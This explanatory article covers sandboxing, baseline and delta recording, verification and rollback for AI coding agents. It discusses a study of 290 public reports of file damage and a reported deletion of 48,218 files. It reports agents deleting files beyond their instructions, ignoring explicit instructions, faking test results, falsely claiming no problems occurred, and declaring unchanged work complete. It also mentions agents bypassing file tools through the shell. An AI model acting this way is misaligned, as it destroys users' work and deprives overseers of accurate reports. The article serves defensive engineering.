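# Sandboxing risky file and system changes by AI agents, and recording the state before and after for verification

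## What is recorded before and after a risky change, and why the order matters

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading and editing files, running commands and acting on the output, often for dozens of steps before a person checks the work. The model only produces text. A program around it, the *harness*, runs the tool calls in that text and applies the permissions. *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of the field by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), also counts memory, validators and feedback channels as part of the harness. The agent's *workspace* is the set of files, installed packages, settings and running programs it works on for a task. A *mutation* is any change the agent makes there or to another system it can reach.

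Most changes are easy to see and repair, but some do damage that nobody notices for a while. For example, a clean-up script may empty a folder that no test reads, or a package upgrade may break another program. One answer is to make the risky change in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can reach or change, and to keep records that let somebody inspect and undo the change before anything depends on it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, gives two reasons for sandboxing: it contains side effects, and it makes failures diagnosable and rollback feasible. The practice combines older ideas from databases, version control and operating systems, but it is not an established standard, and the systems that follow it record quite different things.

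### The sequence

1. Record the *baseline*: the state before the change, including file contents, test results and the environment. Keep with it a *rollback reference*, an identifier (a snapshot ID, say) from which someone can restore that state.
2. Run the change in isolation, so that the real files stay as they were.
3. Record the *delta*, the difference between the baseline and the state after the change.
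4. Verify. *Verification* means checks that decide whether to accept the change, made by something other than the agent's own claim.
5. *Commit*, which means accepting the changes into the real workspace, or roll back. (A Git commit is something else: a saved version in the version-control program Git.)

The changes stay in *staging*, separate from the real files, until step 5. A *snapshot* is a stored copy of file state at one moment. A *checkpoint* is a saved state to return to, and in some systems it includes running programs as well as files.

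The baseline is recorded first because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. SE-ML's *Rollback & Reversibility*, a guide for teams that use coding agents, tells developers to run the linter and the tests and look for unsaved edits before the agent starts, because if the code were already broken, they could not tell the agent's failures from older ones. Fu and colleagues start earlier, in the planning stage of a loop of planning, executing and verifying. The plan names the relevant files, the validation commands, the rollback points and the risky operations, so the checks exist before anyone has seen a result they might want to excuse.

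The delta should be recorded before verification because the checks themselves change the system. A test run writes caches and logs, and sometimes database rows. If the delta is recorded after the tests, it will mix these changes with the agent's.

A sandboxed agent's changes can still reach the host before anyone verifies them. Docker's *Workspace trust*, a documentation page for its agent sandboxes, warns that with the default direct mount, an agent's edits appear on the host immediately. The agent can edit build files and Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically), so unreviewed code can run on the host the next time the developer builds the project.

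*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) retells a practitioner's account of a resumed agent that inherited a clean working directory and a nearly finished task list, although the earlier attempt had changed nothing. The resumed agent ticked off the remaining items and declared the task complete, also without changing anything. This is one anecdote, but comparing the starting and ending versions takes almost no effort and would have shown that they were identical.

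### What a verdict covers

Write S0 for the baseline and S1 for the state after the change. Then

S1 = S0 + delta

where the delta is a list of operations (add this file, replace these lines, delete that one) and the plus sign means carrying them out on S0. The notation is slightly misleading, because the same operations on a different starting state can produce a broken program, or fail to apply at all.

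Verification runs a set of checks C on S1 in an environment E, meaning the operating system, package versions and settings. So a verdict depends on four things:

verdict = V(S0, delta, E, C)

Jarmak's rule is that a pass for one version never carries over to another, however small the difference. The acceptance record Jarmak proposes so names the version being judged, the base it applies to, the verifier's version and the environment. If any of the four changes, the old verdict no longer applies. The record also allows a third status besides accepted and rejected, *indeterminate*, for a run that timed out or tested the wrong files. Such a run gives no information about the code, so the right response is to verify again.

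E is easy to forget, but Fu and colleagues point out that without a stable sandbox, a failure may reflect drift in the environment rather than the edit. C matters because an agent that is allowed to edit the tests can make a failing change pass. Jarmak's review pipeline reads its rules from the base branch, which the proposed change can't alter. If those rules are missing, the pipeline fails instead of running an empty list and accepting every change.

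The most common reason a verdict lapses is probably that S0 goes out of date. While the agent works, a colleague or a second agent changes the live workspace from S0 to some other state L. A commit would now produce L + delta, which nobody has tested. Checking for overlapping edits does not catch every conflict. *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes a runtime for several coding agents sharing one repository, gives the example of an agent that renames a function on line 1 while another adds a call to the old name on line 40. The edits merge cleanly because they touch different lines, but the program no longer builds. Aegis OS compares three versions of each file (the recorded baseline, the live file and the agent's copy) and merges the newer live changes into the agent's copy. It can then run a check, such as a compile, inside the sandbox before it writes anything to the live files. That check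 is optional, and without it the merge relies on the line comparison alone, which does not detect the call to the old function name.

### Two hundred tests

Suppose five of a project's 200 tests fail before an edit (a, b, c, d and e) and five fail after it (a, b, c, f and g).

| Tests | Before | After | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | fail | fail | already failing |
| d, e | fail | pass | fixed |
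| f, g | pass | fail | broken |
| the other 193 | pass | pass | no change seen |

A verifier that stored only totals would compare 5 with 5 and find no change. The difference between the totals is the number of newly broken tests minus the number of newly fixed ones, here 2 − 2 = 0. It would also be zero if the edit had broken no tests and fixed none, or broken five and fixed five. The baseline therefore has to record each test's result by name. The natural acceptance rule is then that no test may pass on S0 and fail on S1, which this edit violates twice.

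*Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026), a case study of one operator's system for running coding agents, describes a similar case. A check on a fix gave different failure counts inside a restricted sandbox and in another sandbox outside it, and only the counts from outside matched the baseline. The operator's summary gives the restricted sandbox as the cause of the failures inside it. That may well be true, but the summary lacks test-level results, the size of the suite and the environment of the baseline run, and the paper concludes that the explanation "is not established".

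Per-test results have two weaknesses. First, tests a, b and c fail both before and after the edit, so they can't be used to detect whether the edit broke the code they cover in some new way. This is the best argument for SE-ML's stricter requirement that every test pass before the agent starts, even if many real projects cannot meet it. Second, some tests are flaky, meaning they pass on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed, so an edit can appear to have fixed or broken them by chance. Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of 1,960 open-source Java projects, in which developers reran 3.2 percent of automated builds and 67.73 percent of those changed outcome. The larger figure applies only to builds that somebody already suspected, but it is reason enough to rerun f and g on S0 before blaming the agent.

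### Fingerprints and copies

One kind of baseline is a list of file hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents that changes if even one byte changes. With the common SHA-256 method, each hash takes 32 bytes, so a list for 10,000 files needs about 320 kilobytes plus the file names. Comparing the lists from before and after the change shows which files appeared, changed or vanished. Because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, the lists don't show which lines changed and can't be used to restore anything.

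Restoring the earlier state requires a baseline that stores file contents. This takes more space, though *copy-on-write* reduces the amount by sharing unchanged data and copying a file or block only when something first modifies it. Deltas used for rollback also have to store the contents they restore. *StagedWorkspace* (2026), a system for agents that edit documents, spreadsheets and presentations, rolls back changes by applying inverse patches, and the inverse patch for a deleted paragraph has to contain that paragraph.

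Copying old files back is not enough to restore an earlier state, because it leaves behind every file the agent created. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a full procedure that compares the current file tree with the target, deletes the paths that the target lacks, and writes back the rest. This removes created files and restores deleted ones, but only on the paths that the system tracks.

Files and data outside those paths can matter more than the code. *Returning to Development States* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers froze a sandbox partway through a task involving a warehouse database, then started fresh agents, each with the same remaining budget of 200,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The agent solved the task in 0 of 5 runs when it started from scratch, 0 of 5 when the saved code changes were restored but the database was not, and 4 of 5 when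 the full snapshot was restored. One task with five runs per condition is too little evidence for a general success rate, but the full snapshot helped here because the final check needed the database, which a record of code changes does not contain.

### Where the rollback reference has to lie

A baseline for rollback is useful only if it survives the change it protects against. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes that an agent with a shell can erase files, leak data and even rewrite the rules meant to restrain it. If the baseline is stored inside the workspace, a command that destroys the workspace can destroy the baseline too. This can happen by accident, for example when a clean-up command has the wrong path.

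AgentRewind keeps its snapshot repository outside the workspace. That helps against accidents, but a process with the user's ordinary rights can still write to any other folder the user can write to, so protecting the snapshots depends on permissions. Jarmak requires that no credential available to the agent can delete, rewrite or replace recovery material, or shorten how long the system keeps it. This includes indirect routes, such as an agent that cannot delete a snapshot but can grant itself a role that allows it. *Beyond the Agent Harness* applies the same reasoning to the verifier, which runs on a separate host and signs its results with a key that the agent's sandbox does not contain.

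### Which changes are high-risk

Doing all this for every small change would be wasteful, so a harness needs a way to sort changes by risk. Fu and colleagues propose three tiers. A read-only tier covers browsing and searching the repository and analysing logs. A sandbox-edit tier adds local patches, test runs and temporary package installation inside an isolated workspace. Full access covers network use, credentials, deployment, publishing packages, destructive file operations and rewriting Git history. Every action in this last tier should wait for a person's approval, because the consequences can extend beyond the sandbox.

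The effects of the last two items on that list can stay on one machine, but the items are presumably included because they can destroy what a rollback would need. A mutation is high-risk when it reaches past the workspace or can't easily be undone, and this depends on where the command runs at least as much as on its name. For example, deleting a directory tree is routine in a disposable copy but may cause serious data loss in someone's home directory.

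The boundaries between the tiers are blurry. Installing a package usually means downloading it, so a sandbox-edit action can also involve network access. Read-only access prevents changes but not disclosure, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* mentions supposedly read-only commands that start other programs. The number of tiers also varies. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) has five, which it assigns to agents by role. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, classifies individual calls by what would happen if they were replayed. It separates writes that are safe to repeat from writes that are not, and has two further classes for external side effects and "unknown". The read-only tier is the most widely adopted. All four of the model providers' coding agents that *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined have a read-only planning mode.

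### Ways to isolate a change

The simplest method is to copy the directory and have the agent work in the copy. Comparing it with the original then shows what changed in the copy. A program can still write elsewhere by using a full path, so this method protects against bad edits but gives little protection against bad commands.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network while sharing the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. It starts quickly, and stray writes stay inside it, as they do by default in Docker, unless someone mounts a host folder into it.

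A virtual machine runs a whole guest operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. This is usually thought to isolate more strongly, because the guest reaches the host through a lower-level interface, so less of the host's kernel code has to be trustworthy. In *Say Goodbye to Virtualization for a Safer Cloud*, Williams, Koller and Lum (2018) agree that a lower-level interface has this benefit but argue that it can be achieved without virtualization.

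A union filesystem stacks a writable layer on top of a read-only one and presents the two as a single tree. Reads of unchanged files come from the lower layer, while the upper one stores writes and markers for deleted files. This suits recording state before and after a change, since the upper layer holds only the changes and discarding it undoes them. However, it covers only files, and agents also change databases and cloud services, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) observes.

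### Databases, Solitude and TxOS

Database designers faced the same underlying problem long before AI agents existed. A transaction groups several changes so that all of them take effect or none do (atomicity), the data still obey their rules afterwards (consistency), others can't see unfinished work (isolation), and accepted work survives a crash (durability). The terms "commit" and "rollback" come from transactions.

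*Application-Level Isolation and Recovery with Solitude* (Jain, Shafique and colleagues, 2008) applied copy-on-write isolation to untrusted desktop and server programs. By default, a program in Solitude could read the real files, but its writes went to a private layer that the user could discard. Only the owner could commit those writes to the real files, and only from outside the sandbox. In case a user committed something bad and found out later, Solitude logged which programs had read the committed files and what those programs then changed. It sent the logs to a separate machine so that an attacker could not easily destroy them.

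*Operating System Transactions* (Porter, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009) presented TxOS, a version of Linux that let programmers wrap ordinary system calls in a transaction. One use was software installation. If an install fails, aborting the transaction removes only the installer's changes, whereas restoring a checkpoint of the whole disk also erases unrelated work that other programs have done since the checkpoint. Installing OpenSSH in a transaction took about 10 percent longer. By default, an abort did not revert the program's own memory.

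The two systems treat an outdated S0 differently. Solitude commits a modified file if nobody has changed the real copy since the sandbox first copied it. Suppose an agent adds a function call to one file while a colleague renames that function in another. Solitude would commit the agent's file, with its call to the old name, because nobody else had edited that file. TxOS also tracks what a transaction has read. If the agent's transaction had read the colleague's file, either the rename would have to wait or the transaction would abort, so no commit would depend on an outdated version. However, a long transaction can make everyone else wait, and an agent's session may last hours. The system described in *User-level operating system transactions* (Spinellis, 2009) avoids locking individual system calls and checks for conflicts only at commit time, which seems to suit long sessions better.

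Porter and colleagues also found a limit that recording cannot remove. A program cannot send a message outside the system and receive the reply within the same transaction. If the system holds the message until commit, the reply never comes, and if it sends the message immediately, an abort cannot recall it. A change outside the workspace, such as a sent email or a deleted cloud volume, is an *external effect*. When rollback cannot undo an external effect, the remaining option is a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a second email with a correction.

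## Files damaged by agents, in 290 public reports and one deletion of 48,000 files

A file can be restored if a copy of it survives, but coding agents have still destroyed many files permanently. Zhong, Liao and colleagues describe *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* as the first systematic study of the problem. They collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files or of flaws that would have let them do so.

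Of the 290 reports, 205 are GitHub issues. The others come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), a US government catalogue of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, where somebody demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 as weaknesses, flaws that nobody had shown to cause harm. The study's figures on causes cover all 290 reports, but those on harm cover only the 207 incidents and exploits.

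The researchers read 100 reports to define labels for harm and cause, and an agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output by hand and refined the definitions. This is more reliable than agent labelling alone, but people who check a suggested label tend to accept it, and the paper's description of its method gives no rate of agreement. A difference of a few percentage points between two categories is therefore weak evidence that one is more common than the other.

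### What happened to the files

| | Share of reports in which the answer was known |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | overwrote files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Harm outside the project | 42% (system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| How the agent reacted | carried on as if nothing were wrong 68%, acknowledged the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
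| When the user noticed | immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Recovery | impossible for some or all of the data 40%, laborious 29%, easy 31% |

Overwriting is slightly more common than deletion and probably harder to spot, because the file is still there. Agents replaced source code with placeholder stubs, cut files to zero bytes and overwrote real data with generated data.

Much of the damage was outside the project folder, where agents often have good reasons to work. Package managers write to shared directories, and many programs read settings from the user's home folder. While installing a server, one agent corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, which destroyed the user's other server configurations and access tokens. A baseline that covers only the project would miss harm to system files and the user's other files, which accounts for 29 percent of the reports.

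The agents' reactions are the study's best argument for independent verification. In about four out of five reports where the reaction is known, the agent either carried on regardless or gave a false account. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file, and others faked test results or invented recovery steps.

Forty percent of the losses were permanent. In 23 percent of all losses, everything was lost for good, such as personal data without a backup, and in 17 percent, only some of it was, such as work not yet committed to Git. A rollback cannot undo a leak, such as that of a password.

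### Causes

The researchers found that the model contributed to the damage in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review of approval requests in 105. The counts overlap because a report can have several causes.

The most common model failure, in 130 reports, was an action that did not match what the user wanted. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. In 27 reports, the agent understood the task but used the tool incorrectly. For example, one agent tried to delete a file named "~" and removed the user's home directory, because an unescaped tilde stands for that directory in a shell command.

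Explicit instructions did not reliably prevent the damage, and in 56 reports the agent failed to follow them. Sometimes it ignored an instruction that was still in its context (the text the model can take into account), which a better model might do less often. In 28 reports, the instruction had dropped out of the context when the harness condensed a long session to save space, so even a better model could not have followed it.

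Many harnesses closely control their own file-reading and file-editing tools but also let the agent run shell commands, which those controls don't cover. This gap appears in 77 reports. Some harnesses also check the text of each command against a list of forbidden patterns, but many commands can delete a file, and a command's text may not show what it will do. For example, a user asked to approve `python3 setup.py` can't tell from the prompt what the script will do. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of such prompts. The researchers' remedy is YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until a user accepts them.

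### Who writes a report

A developer who loses a month of work is probably more likely to report it than one who repairs a file with a single Git command, so permanent losses may be overrepresented in the reports. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that agents caused 1,000 losses, of which 100 were permanent. If people reported half of the permanent losses and one in twelve of the others, there would be 50 reports of permanent loss and 75 of recoverable loss. Permanent losses would make up 40 percent of the reports, although they were only 10 percent of all losses. The study's 40 percent therefore can't be read as the chance that damage by an agent is permanent.

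The reports also leave out damage that nobody notices, so the finding that 83 percent of users noticed immediately is almost certainly too high. Some of that damage will be permanent by the time anyone finds it. The 8 percent of users who never noticed are in the data only because security researchers described their cases. Those researchers tend to look for leaks, and exploits make up nearly a quarter of the 207 reports behind the harm figures, so the share of leaks partly reflects what the researchers chose to investigate.

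The counts can't show which product is safer either, because they don't account for how many sessions each product ran. Anthropic's agent Claude Code appears in 97 reports, OpenAI's Codex in 61 and GitHub's Copilot in 28. A product whose users file bugs in a public tracker will also have more public reports than one whose users write to a support desk.

Some reports blame the wrong program. In March 2026, *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) relayed a user's claim that Claude Code was wiping uncommitted work every ten minutes by running a hard reset, a Git command that discards changes to tracked files. Git's log had more than 95 entries at exact ten-minute intervals, and a test edit vanished when the next reset was due. The user later withdrew the claim, in an update quoted on Hacker News, because the cause was a tool they had built and left running for testing.

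The resets were real, but the log did not record which program ran them. One commenter pointed out that turning Claude Code off for ten minutes would have shown whether it was responsible. A baseline and a delta also record what changed but not which program changed it, so changes can be attributed to the agent only if nothing else could write to the workspace at the time.

The study is still good evidence that these kinds of damage occur and of how they happen, but it can't show the risk per session.

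### The deletion of 48,218 files

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data. The developer told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild a test environment called the mirror after clearing out the old one.

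Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 *junctions*, which are Windows entries that look like folders but point to other folders on the same computer. The junctions led back to the live working files, perhaps to avoid copying large data folders into the mirror.

The project had a script for building the mirror, but it could not refresh an existing mirror in place. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, which draws on an archived copy of the post, adds that the agent therefore wrote its own clean-up script. The script went through the junctions and deleted what lay behind them. In 103 seconds it removed 55,550 files, about 540 per second:

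55,550 files removed − 7,332 files in the old mirror = 48,218 live files

The agent then told the developer, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." Acknowledging the harm, as this agent did, was less common in the study.

The script had a safeguard against following links, but accounts differ on why it failed. Centrum.cz reports that the script was supposed to skip symbolic links, the more familiar kind of pointer to another file or folder, but a junction is not an ordinary symbolic link. TechRadar reports that the safeguard protected the folders at the level of the junctions but not the folders nested below them. Both explanations could be true, and neither article reproduces the script. Either way, a reviewer who skimmed the code would have found a line that seemed to deal with links.

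The account rests on that one Reddit post, which is no longer online. Outlets in several languages carried the story, but they are not independent sources. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, for example, cites only TechRadar, and Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* presents the deletion as the developer's claim. The figures add up, but this is weak evidence because invented figures could add up too. Anyone with a Windows computer can check the mechanism without relying on the post, by putting a junction in a test folder and seeing whether a clean-up script follows it.

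### Why Git could not restore the files

Git keeps its records in a folder named `.git`, normally inside the project. Four parts of it matter here:

- `objects` holds the contents of saved file versions, each under a name derived from its hash. Git commits and directory listings are objects too.
- `refs` holds the names of branches, each with the hash of its latest Git commit.
- `logs` holds the earlier positions of those branches.
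- `index` is a single file that lists the tracked paths, each with the hash of its contents.

To restore a deleted file from the index, Git looks up the file's path, reads the hash stored with it, and writes out the contents of the object with that hash. According to Centrum.cz, the script had deleted `objects`, `refs` and `logs`, while the index still listed 7,221 paths. Git could therefore find a file's name and hash but not its contents. The hashes were useful only for checking whether a file recovered from elsewhere was the right version.

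The damage fits TechRadar's version of the fault. The index is a file directly inside `.git`, and the three lost parts are folders nested within `.git`. If one of the junctions led to `.git`, a safeguard that stopped one level down would have produced this result. This is only a guess from the published details.

Zhong and colleagues had already pointed out that Git stores its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete like any other. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) therefore distinguishes a local repository from an independent backup.

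Many commenters on Reddit blamed the developer for not pushing the project to GitHub, and the developer admitted to not using it properly. Pushing would have helped, but probably less than the commenters assumed. The script deleted 48,218 live files, and Git was tracking only 7,221 paths, so a complete copy of the latest version on GitHub could have restored at most 15 percent of the files. The rest were presumably files that Git did not track, such as market data, though some may have been Git's own objects. The restored files would have included most of the code, which may well have been the hardest part to replace.

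Claude Code's built-in undo would not have helped either, because it does not cover files that shell commands delete, according to product documentation cited by Türkiye Gazetesi. Some commenters suggested file-recovery software or Shadow Copy, a Windows feature that keeps earlier versions of files. No definite information has come out about how much the developer recovered, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*.

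### Links as leaks in isolation

The mirror was supposed to isolate the repairs from the live files. A copied folder isolates changes only if every path inside it leads to something also inside it. The damage a link can do depends on its type and on what a program does with it.

| Link inside the copy | Program deletes the link | Program enters the link and deletes files | Program edits a file through the link |
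|---|---|---|---|
| Junction or symbolic link to a live folder | live files survive | live files are gone | live file changes |
| Hard link (a second name for one live file) | live file survives | does not apply | live file changes if the program writes to it in place |

A hard link is another name for a file's stored contents, so an edit under one name can also appear under the other. Hard links are easy to overlook because they do not point to another path.

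Links can also keep damage out of the records. If a harness had recorded a baseline and a delta for the mirror alone, without following links, the delta would have shown the 7,332 deletions the job required, and a verifier would have had no reason to object. The loss would have appeared only in a record of the live folder, which nobody expected to change. A baseline for work on a copy should therefore also cover the originals, if only with a list of hashes.

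Agents can usually handle a symbolic link when it is part of the task. Zhong and colleagues gave several agents 112 simple file tasks, some of which went through symbolic links. Codex completed all of the tasks with links, Claude Code 95 percent, Copilot 86 percent and Google's Gemini 63 percent. Each task was a single operation, such as reading or copying one file, so these results are weak evidence of how agents would handle a bulk deletion involving 614 links.

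### Checks that would have stopped the deletion

One check is to resolve every path before deleting anything, replacing each link in the path with its target. Suppose `D:\mirror\data` is a junction to `D:\live\data`, and the script is about to delete `D:\mirror\data\prices.csv`. The path begins with `D:\mirror`, so a test of the text alone would allow the deletion. The resolved path is `D:\live\data\prices.csv`, which is outside the mirror, so the script should stop.

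The script still has to remove the junctions themselves, and their resolved paths are outside the mirror too. The rule therefore needs a little care:

1. Resolve the folder that contains the item, and continue only if that folder is the mirror or lies inside it.
2. If the item is a link of any kind, remove the link without entering it.
3. If it is an ordinary file, delete it. If it is an ordinary folder, apply the same rule to its contents and then remove the empty folder.

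The comparison in step 1 should use whole folder names, because `D:\mirror_old` also begins with `D:\mirror`. A trial run that only counts the files would have been a useful second test, because the same faulty method of walking through folders would have found 55,550 files instead of the 7,332 the mirror was supposed to hold.

The agent may write this check itself and get it wrong, as it did with the safeguard in this case. A harness could instead supply a tested deletion tool, but an agent with a shell can bypass it, as agents did with other file tools in the study's reports.

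Making the originals read-only is more reliable because the operating system then blocks the deletion, whatever the script contains. The harness can mount the live folder read-only in the agent's environment or run the agent under an account that has no right to change or delete anything there. A junction does not get around this, since Windows checks the account's rights to the folder the junction points to. The script would have emptied the mirror and then failed on the live files. The job needed only read access to the originals, so the restriction would have hardly hindered it. Copying the accepted repairs into the live folder would take a separate step with write access, but that step should wait for verification anyway.

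Making everything read-only except the mirror is even safer. Anyone who lists protected folders has to anticipate where the links lead, and the developer apparently did not expect the job to reach the live files.

A rollback reference outside the tree, along with the stored file contents it points to, would have made the loss repairable, though it would not have stopped the deletion. Those contents would have had to include the files Git does not track, which were probably the large majority here. An ordinary backup folder on the same computer might not have been enough, because the script would have emptied it too if one of the junctions had led to it.

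## Git worktrees and the checkpoints built into coding tools

Most coding agents work in a Git repository, and Git can supply a baseline, a delta and a rollback reference without extra software. The baseline is a Git commit, which stores the hash of a *tree*, a listing of the project's files and folders with a hash for each. Changing one byte in a file changes that file's hash, the hash of every folder listing above it, and the hash of the commit, so a commit hash identifies the exact contents of every file in that version. The delta is a *diff* between two commits. The rollback reference is a *ref*, a name such as a branch or tag that points to a commit. The ref matters because Git's routine clean-up can delete a commit that no ref leads to.

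### What a worktree isolates

A *worktree* is an additional working folder attached to the same repository, usually with its own branch. CleverThis' *Git Worktree Sandbox Module* (2026), the documentation of one agent framework's sandbox, describes a full cycle:

1. The harness notes the current Git commit as the base, then creates a new branch and a worktree in a temporary folder.
2. The agent writes its changes there. The diff between the base and the new branch is the delta.
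3. If the operator approves, the harness makes a Git commit in the worktree and merges it into the original branch.
4. The harness removes the worktree and deletes the temporary branch.

One function call does all of step 3, so any verification has to finish before that call. The documented cycle has no step that runs tests.

Rolling back is easy before the merge: the harness resets the worktree to the base and runs `git clean -fd`, which deletes new files. The command skips files that Git ignores, so an old build folder can survive into the next attempt. After the merge, the harness rolls back by running `git reset --hard` on the original branch, which CleverThis warns affects any other worktree or process using that branch. The reset also discards uncommitted edits to tracked files there and drops any commits added since the merge.

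| Each worktree has its own | All worktrees of a repository share |
|---|---|
| files on disk | stored file contents (`objects`) |
| staging area (`index`) | branches, tags and stashed changes |
| checked-out branch | hooks and, by default, settings |

An agent can reset its own worktree without changing the user's files, but deleting another branch or installing a Git hook changes the repository that all the worktrees share. Like a copied folder, a worktree doesn't stop a program from using a full path to write elsewhere. If programs in two worktrees use the same local database, they also change the same data.

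A new worktree contains only the files in the Git commit it starts from. It lacks the user's uncommitted edits, the installed packages and ignored files such as `.env`, which often holds passwords and settings. Tests may fail for that reason alone, so the baseline tests should run in the worktree, not in the original folder. Linking the missing folders in from the original recreates the hazard of the mirror whose junctions led to 48,218 live files.

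### A checkpoint that leaves the staging area alone

Sometimes the agent has to start from the user's current files, including unfinished edits and new files. SE-ML's recipe is to run `git add -A` and then either stash the changes or make a Git commit. Both options change the staging area, the list of file versions that the next commit will contain. A user who had staged half of their edits for a separate commit would lose that selection. Stashing also removes the edits from the folder, so the agent would start from the last commit.

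Git can use a different index file for a single command, which avoids both problems. On Linux or macOS:

```
idx=$(mktemp)
cp "$(git rev-parse --git-path index)" "$idx"
GIT_INDEX_FILE="$idx" git add -A
tree=$(GIT_INDEX_FILE="$idx" git write-tree)
before=$(git commit-tree "$tree" -p HEAD -m "before agent task")
git update-ref refs/agent/before "$before"
```

The first two lines copy the real index to a temporary file. `git add -A` then stores the contents of every changed or new file and lists them in the copy. `git write-tree` turns that list into a tree and prints its hash. `git commit-tree` creates a commit from the tree, with the current commit as its parent, without moving any branch. Finally, `git update-ref` gives the new commit a name so that Git's clean-up doesn't delete it. The name does not appear in the list of branches.

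Suppose the last Git commit contains version 1 of `app.py`. The user has staged version 2 and then edited the file to version 3. The directory also contains a new file, `notes.txt`, and an ignored file, `.env`. The checkpoint will contain version 3 and `notes.txt` but not `.env`, and the staging area will still hold version 2. To save the staging area as well, the harness can run `git write-tree` on the real index and give the resulting tree its own ref.

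After the agent finishes, the same commands with the name `refs/agent/after` record the new state, and `git diff refs/agent/before refs/agent/after` prints the changes, including files the agent created. To restore the old contents, the harness can run `git restore --source=refs/agent/before --worktree :/`, but it also has to delete the files that the diff lists as added.

The checkpoint misses a good deal:

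- **Ignored files.** These include `.env`, installed packages and often local database files. Adding `-f` to `git add` would include them, but it could also copy passwords and gigabytes of packages into the repository.
- **Files outside the repository**, such as settings in the home folder.
- **Files behind a symbolic link.** Git stores the path that the link points to and nothing that lies there.
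- **Repositories inside the repository.** For each of these, Git stores only a commit hash, so uncommitted edits inside them are missing.
- **Databases and running programs.** SE-ML recommends separate backups for databases, and restoring a running program requires its memory as well as its files.

The checkpoint also sits in the project's `.git` folder, where the clean-up script in the September case destroyed the stored objects. The harness can copy the ref to a repository that the agent cannot write to. Some products instead keep a *shadow repository*, a second Git repository in another folder that records the same project files.

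### Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor

Many coding tools now make checkpoints automatically. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Google's *Checkpointing* for Gemini CLI, and the agent documentation for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

| | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it saves | at every user prompt | when the user approves a tool that modifies files; off by default | before significant changes by the agent |
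| Changes made by shell commands | not covered | a snapshot covers all project files, but the page does not say whether a shell command triggers one | not stated |
| Where the record is | with the saved conversation | shadow repository in the home folder | on the local machine, separate from Git |
| Conversation after a restore | the user chooses whether to rewind it | rewound, and the tool proposes the same call again | unchanged |

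Whether a checkpoint covers shell commands depends on what triggers a save and which files the save contains. If an agent edits `a.py` with its editing tool and then runs a shell command that empties `data.csv`, rewinding Claude Code restores `a.py` but leaves `data.csv` empty. Gemini CLI takes a snapshot of the whole project before the edit, so restoring that snapshot should bring back both files, unless Git ignores `data.csv`. If the shell command ran first, the snapshot might already contain the empty file.

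Claude Code's checkpoints have other gaps. Rewinding usually does not undo edits by *subagents*, helper agents that the main agent delegates work to, and it skips symbolic and hard links with a warning. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one, unless the user changes that setting. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history. The checkpoints are useful for undoing an edit, but a verifier who used them as the delta would miss everything the agent did through the shell.

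GitHub's Copilot CLI takes the opposite approach. According to GitHub, it saves a snapshot at each prompt, and rewinding reverts the entire workspace, including changes made by shell commands and the user's own manual edits. Rewinding also deletes every file created since the snapshot, whatever its Git status, and users can't undo it. This repairs more of the agent's damage but can also destroy the user's work. A harness could avoid this loss by taking a new checkpoint before restoring an old one. Checkpoints on Replit, a hosted development platform, also include connected databases, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

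Leaving the conversation unchanged when files are restored can also cause problems. After a restore in Cursor, the agent's context still describes edits that no longer exist, and the agent may build on them. Programs built on Anthropic's software kit for agents have the same problem because the kit restores only files, using a message's identifier to mark the restore point, according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*. But an agent that still has the failed attempt in its context is less likely to repeat it, which is a good reason to let the user choose whether to rewind the conversation too, as Claude Code does.

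A checkpoint feature can also fail without anyone noticing. Tabnine, which makes a similar command-line agent, warns that its checkpointing silently saves nothing if Git isn't installed. In the forum thread *Revert changes not actually reverting*, Cursor's staff confirmed a bug in which the revert button failed to restore files for some users. They advised users to run `git commit -am "checkpoint"` before each session and `git checkout .` to go back. These commands give only partial protection, because the first doesn't save files that Git does not yet track, and the second doesn't remove new files that the agent created.

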